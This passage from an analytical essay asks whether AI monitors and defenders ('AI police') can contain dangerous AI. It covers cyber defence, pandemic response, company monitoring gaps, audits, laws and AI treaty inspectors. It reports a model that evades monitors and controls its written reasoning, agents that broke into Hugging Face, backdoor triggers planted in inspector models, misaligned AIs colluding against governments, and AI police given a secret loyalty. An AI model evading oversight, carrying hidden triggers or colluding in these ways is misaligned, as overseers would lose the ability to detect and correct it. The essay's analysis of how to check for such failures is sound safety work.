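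The NCSC suggests judging each kind of automatic action by features such as how far its effects reach and whether people can undo it. An AI might then isolate a single laptop by itself but need permission to disconnect a hospital. This would recover some of the lost speed. The agency is also building Cyber Shield, a system in which AI agents would find and fix weaknesses in government networks and essential services. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a British government case study, describes trials of leading models in the government's own defences. But Chismon thinks the problem of making independent defensive action safe enough is still unsolved, and he warned organisations not to wait for AI to protect them.

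### Attacks on real organisations

If AI gave attackers a large advantage, break-ins should be rising. On 3 November the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, but the evidence so far was mixed. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that software makers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the project that maintains Linux, which runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand in a month. Experts had not seen a matching rise in attackers' use of such flaws.

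Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were combining tools meant for testing defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new. Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that reached real organisations' systems during security tests over the summer had also used mostly basic methods, such as reusing exposed passwords.

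These reports are consistent if defenders are ahead in finding new flaws but behind in repairing old ones. AI would then mainly be hurting organisations that had neglected ordinary precautions, and most of them could protect themselves without any AI police. However, the NCSC gave no number for the rise, organisations report only the attacks they notice, and better detection could increase the count. A few months of attacks with cheap models are also weak evidence of what will happen when attackers have something as capable as Astra.

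### Why biology is different

Most of this evidence concerns software, where a patch costs almost nothing to copy and a million computers can install it on the same day. A vaccine, by contrast, needs factories to make each dose and people to deliver it, and some of those who need it may refuse it.

Suppose 100 people have a new disease when doctors first notice it, and the number of cases doubles every week. If designing a vaccine takes eight weeks and delivering it takes another eight, there will be about 6.5 million cases before the vaccine arrives. If AI reduces the design time to almost nothing, there will be about 26,000. If people could deliver a cure within a week, as they can with a software patch, they could end the outbreak at about 200 cases. Better AI shortens the design time, but delivery will still be slow unless somebody builds the factories and stores the equipment beforehand.

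A misaligned AI would have another advantage, because it could use weapons that don't threaten it. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* notes that states soon copy each other's weapons, which limits how long a new one gives any of them an advantage. But an AI doesn't need to breathe, so if it poisoned the air, people would have to spend enormous sums on sealed buildings to survive, while it would spend nothing on protection. Copying its weapon wouldn't help them. The AI might still hold back if it needed people to run the power stations, but that protection would weaken as machines took over the work.

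Biology does give AI police more chances to act before an attack. An attacker needs materials, equipment and a place to work, and AI could help suppliers notice suspicious orders. AI police would therefore probably be more useful for preventing a biological attack than for responding to one. But the monitoring would have to be very reliable, because a single missed order could lead to an outbreak, which can't be patched like a software flaw.

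### A contest with both sides playing

The AI Security Institute could measure the attack-defence balance by repeating its test with an AI defending the network. The defender would be allowed to disconnect machines and change passwords while simulated employees tried to work, so that the researchers could count the outages it caused. They would raise the defender's budget until the attacker succeeded in fewer than one run in twenty, then compare what the two sides had spent. The attacker's model would be several months newer than the defender's in some runs and several months older in others. The institute would repeat the experiment with each generation of AI.

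If the defender needed many times the attacker's budget and the ratio grew with each generation, optimists would have to explain who would pay for such a defence. If the defender won only by shutting the company down, they would have to explain who would accept that. If it held out on a budget similar to the attacker's, even against a somewhat newer model and without disrupting the company's work, Byrnes's pessimism about the attack-defence balance would look wrong for software. An owner might still refuse to let the defender act.

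For biology, the most informative measure would be how long it takes to protect most people in danger after an unfamiliar disease is first detected. Critics would have much less reason to treat biology as a special case if large exercises and real outbreaks showed that AI and prepared factories had cut this time to a few weeks. But if it still took many months while AI made dangerous diseases easier to create, optimists should stop citing success in defending software as evidence that AI police can contain a pandemic.

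## Will competitors pay for AI police, and who will command them?

A company that owns a good monitor may still leave it switched off, because the monitor uses computing power that the company must pay for, makes agents wait for approval and sometimes blocks good work. Engineers also have to deal with false alarms. If there are 200 a day and each takes an engineer 15 minutes to dismiss, the company loses 50 hours of skilled work every day.

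A leading AI company can afford monitoring. But a rival that skips it saves money and ships sooner, while much of the benefit of monitoring goes to strangers the AI would otherwise have harmed.

### One careless developer may be enough

Suppose ten developers each have a 95% chance of monitoring their AIs properly, independently of one another. The chance that all ten do so is 0.95^10, or about 60%, and with twenty developers it falls to 36%. To raise the chance for all ten to 95%, each developer would need about a 99.5% chance of monitoring properly, which is a lot to expect of companies in a race.

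Real developers copy each other and face similar pressure from investors, so their choices aren't independent. If all ten always did the same thing, they would all monitor properly 95% of the time, but the other 5% of the time there would be no careful developer to stop the careless ones. Karnofsky's hope that careful developers can contain careless ones is therefore reasonable if only some developers are careless at any one time, but not if they all become careless together.

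The harm one careless developer can cause also depends on what its AI can do. An unmonitored customer-service agent mostly harms the company's own customers, but an agent that can copy itself across the internet may harm everybody if no one monitors it.

### Precautions cheap enough to spread

Karnofsky has become more hopeful about how much companies must give up to make AI safer. In his earlier essays, he was alarmed that a safe AI might take even 10% more effort than a dangerous one. By July 2025, when he recorded the interview published as 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he had joined Anthropic and believed that a company could get large safety benefits while giving up very little. The two views are compatible, because the 10% was the extra effort needed to make an AI that is actually safe, and his later view is about measures that would only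 reduce the danger. He thinks a leading AI company can develop such measures, show that they don't hurt its business and persuade others to adopt them. He thinks it can also try out policies that regulators might later impose on everyone.

Karnofsky's model is a campaign for cage-free eggs. He told the interviewer, Robert Wiblin, that Open Philanthropy funded campaigners who asked grocers and fast-food companies to promise to buy only cage-free eggs. Ten protesters could be enough to get a promise, and one company's promise led to another's. Karnofsky says this worked only because the change was cheap. He estimates that companies have kept about half of these promises, or perhaps more.

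That is a good result for hens, because a hen outside a cage is better off whatever happens to the others. It would be a much worse result for AI monitoring if a single unmonitored AI could harm everyone. If ten developers each had an independent 50% chance of keeping a promise to monitor, the chance that all ten kept it would be about one in a thousand. Karnofsky wants cheap measures to improve the situation, but he sees no way to reach a low level of risk unless government policy plays an important part.

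He still thinks too many of the people involved want to race, so he rejects the idea that they are in a prisoner's dilemma and secretly wish to slow down. He expects Anthropic's rivals would be delighted if it withdrew, because they would have a better chance of winning and would find it easier to recruit. Even if everyone who shares his worries stayed away from AI companies, he thinks progress would slow only slightly.

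If he is right, few companies will pay for monitoring just because their rivals promise to. A company that doesn't believe in the danger will pay only if monitors cost almost nothing, the law requires them, or they are useful for another reason, such as stopping agents from deleting customers' files.

Karnofsky says he isn't neutral, and his account of the race may have become less accurate since 2025. The July 2026 statement by employees of leading labs suggests that many people in the industry would accept a slower pace if others did too, though most of those employees don't decide how fast their companies move.

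### Where companies have used monitors

Leading developers pay for monitors, but they have left important gaps. For three weeks from 21 July 2026, one researcher from each of two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, tested the system OpenAI uses to watch its own agents. They could read internal code and the monitors' instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that the system had several gaps and that, when the test began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which it trains models by rewarding them for good results. According to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026), OpenAI says it has since patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not checked this.

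The agents that broke into Hugging Face that month were also taking part in an internal exercise, to which OpenAI had not applied its product guardrails. Even a company that cares only about sales has a reason to monitor its products, because customers notice when a product misbehaves. It has less commercial reason to monitor internal work such as training runs, which nobody outside the company sees, so gaps are more likely there.

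OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in late October. The system's layers include probes that read a model's internal activity, AI reviewers and investigators, and people who respond to incidents.

Layers can make monitoring much cheaper. Suppose that having an AI reviewer read an agent's work costs as much as the work itself. If a nearly free probe reads everything and sends only the most suspicious 5% to the reviewer, monitoring adds about 5% to the cost of the work instead of 100%. But if the probe misses a fifth of all misconduct, even a perfect reviewer won't catch that fifth. A company under pressure can also save money by sending less to the reviewer, which outsiders would find hard to notice.

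Anthropic has allowed a similar test. In March, METR (2026) reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and found several weaknesses. Anthropic has patched some of them, and METR judged that none severely undermined the main claims in the company's risk report.

In the summer of 2025, the rivals OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, and both published their findings in August. Anthropic's tests included an AI agent that put OpenAI's models in simulated situations and looked for misbehaviour. Each company found faults in the other's models. The exercise shows that competitors can let each other's AIs examine their own. But both companies disclosed little that was private, because the models were already on sale. Neither let the other watch its training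 runs or its internal agents, which would have revealed far more about its plans.

### Auditors and laws

Companies that agree to an inspection can refuse the next one. On 3 December 2026, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January, so the auditors may start work before the standards exist.

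The agreement is voluntary, and auditors have a reason to please the companies that hire them. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $50 million from Enron, an energy company whose accounts it approved. Enron collapsed the following year in one of the largest accounting scandals in American history.

In July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed a law that requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. Illinois is the first American state to require this. An audit makes it harder for a company to claim monitoring that it doesn't do, although it doesn't oblige the company to run monitors. If every large developer must pay for an audit, none gains an advantage by avoiding one. But the law can't do much about a developer in another country, and 2028 is late if Amodei is right that a dangerous swarm could appear within a year.

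Members of Congress have proposed three stronger measures, none of which had become law by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models and let the government block dangerous models. They would also leave stronger state laws in force.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, in its revised form, sets no binding federal safety standards.
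- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

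Liability would give developers a direct reason to pay for monitors. Suppose a monitor would prevent $100 million of expected damage. A company that bears a tenth of the damage will pay up to $10 million for the monitor, while a company that bears all of it will pay up to $100 million. But no company can pay more than it owns, so liability is least effective against the worst disasters.

### How an AI could inspect a rival without revealing its secrets

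Neither the United States nor China can legally require the other's companies to run AI monitors, so the two countries would need an agreement and a way to check compliance. Inspectors could learn the most by reading a rival's code and training records, but the rival wants to keep those secret.

Arms-control researchers have faced the same problem with nuclear warheads. An inspector needs to know that an object is a real warhead, but its owner doesn't want to reveal the design. The researchers have therefore built instruments that take detailed measurements behind a barrier and show the inspector only a green or red light.

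An AI inspector could work in a similar way:

1. The two sides agree on a question, such as whether any training run in a data centre used more computing power than their agreement allows.
2. They choose an AI model, examine it together and record its digital fingerprint, so that each side can later confirm that nobody has changed it.
3. The inspected side runs the model on sealed computers in its own data centre, with no outside connection, and lets it read the records.
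4. The model answers yes or no.
5. Both sides watch while technicians wipe the computers.

The two sides could let an AI inspector read everything because it would be able to report only yes-or-no answers. Each answer carries at most one bit of information, so 1,000 answers carry at most 1,000 bits, while the weights of a large model fill trillions. A human inspector, however, can't forget what they have read. Still, even one bit can reveal whether a rival uses a particular method, so the two sides would have to choose their questions carefully.

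Rival states have yet to show that such a scheme would work. An inspector can judge only the records it receives, so people would still need to track chips and measure electricity use to find a secret data centre. The country that trained the inspector might also have hidden a trigger in it, such as a phrase that makes it always report that all is well, and examining a model doesn't reliably reveal one.

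Requiring both sides to examine the inspector creates another weakness. A side with a copy of the inspector can test false records on it and rewrite them until they pass. It might help if each side had to hand over a digital fingerprint of its records before the two sides chose the inspecting model, so that any later changes could be detected.

False accusations would be a problem too. Suppose one training run in 1,000 breaks the agreement, and the AI inspector catches 90% of violations but wrongly accuses 1% of honest runs. It will accuse about ten honest runs in every 1,000, so only about one accusation in twelve will be true. A government could hardly act on such an accusation without sending people to investigate, and those people would see the secrets the AI was supposed to protect.

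### Who controls the police

Even if AI police worked and everyone paid for them, whoever controlled them might become dangerously powerful. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra makes this objection on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Cotra agrees with Schmidt that people will need AI to protect themselves from AI, as the police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Eventually every army would depend on AI for protection against other armies' AIs. If those AIs were misaligned, they might cooperate against the governments on both sides. But Cotra thinks the situation would be precarious even without misalignment.

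A small lead becomes dangerous when AI speeds up AI research. If AI capability doubled every month instead of every six months, a three-month lead would make the leader's AI eight times as capable as its nearest rival's, instead of 1.4 times. Rival AIs might then be too weak to police the leader's AI, and people would have to rely on that AI (Claude, in Cotra's example) to protect them from itself.

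The police and the army would depend on one company. If its AI had learned to obey the chief executive over the law, the government's AI systems would in effect be double agents. The company might also keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that could threaten the American military.

Several equally capable companies could check each other, but a closer race would leave each less time for safety, and Cotra thinks such a balance would be hard to arrange. Cotra is more interested in two rules. The first would require companies to sell any model they use internally. The second would require them to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls to stop anyone from secretly changing this. A third party would need to verify that companies followed both rules.

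Both rules have drawbacks. If companies had to sell every model they used, they couldn't give defenders a head start, as OpenAI planned to do with Astra's strongest cyber abilities. And an AI that obeys the law is only as good as the people who make the law. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, call a related danger the bad principal problem. Making an AI more faithful to the person who controls it does harm if that person wants to misuse it, and a totalitarian government could use faithful AIs for mass surveillance. AI police would be especially useful to such a government because they would already have access to other people's files and the power to shut down their computers. One remedy is to keep malicious people away from large clusters of computers, but Guest and colleagues acknowledge that restricting access might also concentrate power.

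Supporters of AI policing can answer Cotra that a company whose AI far surpassed every other would be powerful even if nobody had asked it to police anything, and that giving up AI police would leave everyone else with less protection. This answer is good but incomplete, because a company with a contract to guard the army's networks has access that it would otherwise have to steal.

It also helps that most AI police need little authority. A monitor that checks a developer's own agents needs power only over those agents, and one that defends a hospital needs power only over its network. Stopping an AI at large takes broader authority. A government could require a court order for that, make two agencies approve each action, and use monitors from different companies so that no single supplier could abuse them all. But each approval takes time, and people wanted AI police because they can act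 faster than humans.

### Whether protection makes people bolder

AI police might also encourage the race. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but won't keep her from falling. Giving it to her would be wrong, because she would then fall from a greater height.

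They argue that safety measures may have the same effect on AI. If a failure is certain, if failures are worse when AI is more powerful, and if safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful, those measures do more harm than good. The three philosophers offer this as a puzzle with a highly implausible conclusion but find it surprisingly hard to refute.

Suppose that without monitors, an AI would certainly cause a $10 billion disaster in two years. Monitors would either prevent the disaster or delay it by three years, by which time it would cost $1 trillion. The monitors would then be worthwhile only if they had a better than 99% chance of preventing it.

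Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety measures can become near-perfect, because every measure depends at some point on fallible people and equipment. Near-perfect safety also requires great precision, while random uses of a powerful technology can do a lot of damage. Using AI to improve safety might help protection keep pace with danger on average, but protection would sometimes fall behind, which is a serious problem for AI police. If AI police had a 99% chance of staying ahead of the dangerous AIs each month, independent of other months, they would still have about a 45% chance of falling behind at least once in five years.

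But the argument compares only first failures. A fall ends the climber's climb, while a small AI disaster may not stop anyone from building more powerful AI. Without monitors, the world might suffer the $10 billion disaster in two years and the $1 trillion one as well. Cappelen and colleagues consider a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, a town and a city. If nothing can save the town and the city, saving the village is obviously right, even though the first attack will then hit the town and kill more people. They reply that nobody can be so certain that later AI disasters will happen regardless, and that an early disaster might lead people to take precautions that prevent a later one.

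The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether small failures make developers more careful, and events in the summer of 2026 provide some evidence that they do, up to a point. The month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI was holding back some large reinforcement learning runs while it set stricter safety and security requirements. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that one of these runs restarted on 28 August, after the requirements were in place. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of any such run before continuing it. OpenAI became more careful but didn't stop development, and four days after restarting the run it announced its plan to release Astra.

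Some AI policing is also more like a mattress under a climber, which softens a fall, than like chalk, which improves the climber's grip. An AI that patches a hospital's software reduces the damage from any attack, however powerful the attacker has become. Cappelen and colleagues do not object to ordinary measures like this unless they encourage faster development.

Guest and colleagues describe a version of the worry that doesn't assume disaster is certain. A very dangerous AI is bad for its developer too, so the developer won't release it. Making the AI somewhat safer can move it into a "dangerous valley", where releasing it is good for the developer but still bad for society.

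For example, suppose releasing an AI would be worth $1 billion to its developer and $2 billion to society, including the developer. A disaster would cost society $100 billion, and the developer would bear a tenth of that.

| Chance of disaster | Does the developer gain by releasing it? | Expected result for society |
|---|---|---|
| 15%, without a monitor | No | No gain or loss, because the AI stays unreleased |
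| 5%, with a fair monitor | Yes | Loss of $3 billion |
| 1%, with an excellent monitor | Yes | Gain of $1 billion |

In this example, the developer will release the AI whenever the chance of disaster is below 10%, but society gains only if it is below 2%. The fair monitor makes the AI three times safer but leaves society worse off, because the risk falls into the valley between those two figures, where the developer releases the AI even though society loses.

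This objection is stronger than the climber's because it requires only that developers bear part of the harm they cause. The law could remedy the problem by making the developer bear half of the damage. The developer would then release the AI only when the chance of disaster was below 2%, and the valley would disappear. A regulator that had to approve each release, as under the MONITOR Act, could also keep AIs in the valley off the market. Guest and colleagues recommend licensing too, along with outside audits and ways to withdraw an AI after release. With such precautions, they expect AI safety work to be very beneficial overall.

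Guest and colleagues also warn that partial success can give people a false sense of security. In 2023 Microsoft released a version of its Bing chatbot that misbehaved in public. Microsoft could apparently have used existing methods to make it behave better, but Guest and colleagues think it may have been good for the world that the company didn't. The chatbot did little harm and made many people aware of a problem that those methods might not fix in more capable AIs.

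A monitor's statistics can be misleading in the same way. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may have behaved better, but according to eWeek, OpenAI acknowledges that it is also better at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and can sometimes evade monitors under adversarial conditions. A company that cut its spending on monitoring because flags had halved might be making a mistake.

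### What companies do when they fall behind

Independent auditors could find out whether competitors will keep paying for AI police. Every few months, they would publish the share of each company's agents and training runs that its monitors check, and the share of flagged activity that a person or a stronger AI then examines. The most informative figures would come from companies that had just lost the lead to a rival. If those companies kept monitoring nearly everything, including work that customers never see, critics should accept that the safety cost is low enough for competitors to pay. If they cut back, supporters of AI policing should ask for laws instead of expecting competitors to pay voluntarily.

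The auditors could also record what companies do after their monitors improve. If companies shortened their tests and gave agents more authority, and serious incidents did more harm, that would support Cappelen and colleagues' argument. The argument would be weakened if companies kept their other precautions and the harm declined.

AI inspectors need to be tested in a trial between real rivals. Two companies could each practise against a copy of the inspector, then hide violations in their records. A neutral referee would count the violations the inspector caught, the compliant runs it wrongly flagged and the secrets that leaked. If the inspector caught nearly all the violations with few false accusations and no serious leaks, people who think an agreement to slow down can't be verified should reconsider. If the companies learned to fool it by practising, governments would have to rely on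 counting chips and admitting human inspectors.

Auditors could test Cotra's worry by sending AI police an unlawful order, such as to shut down the computers of a newspaper or a rival, that appeared to come from the head of the company or a government minister. If the police refused and reported the order, even after company insiders had spent weeks trying to give them a secret loyalty, people would have some reason to trust them with more authority. If they obeyed, no government should let them act outside their owner's network.
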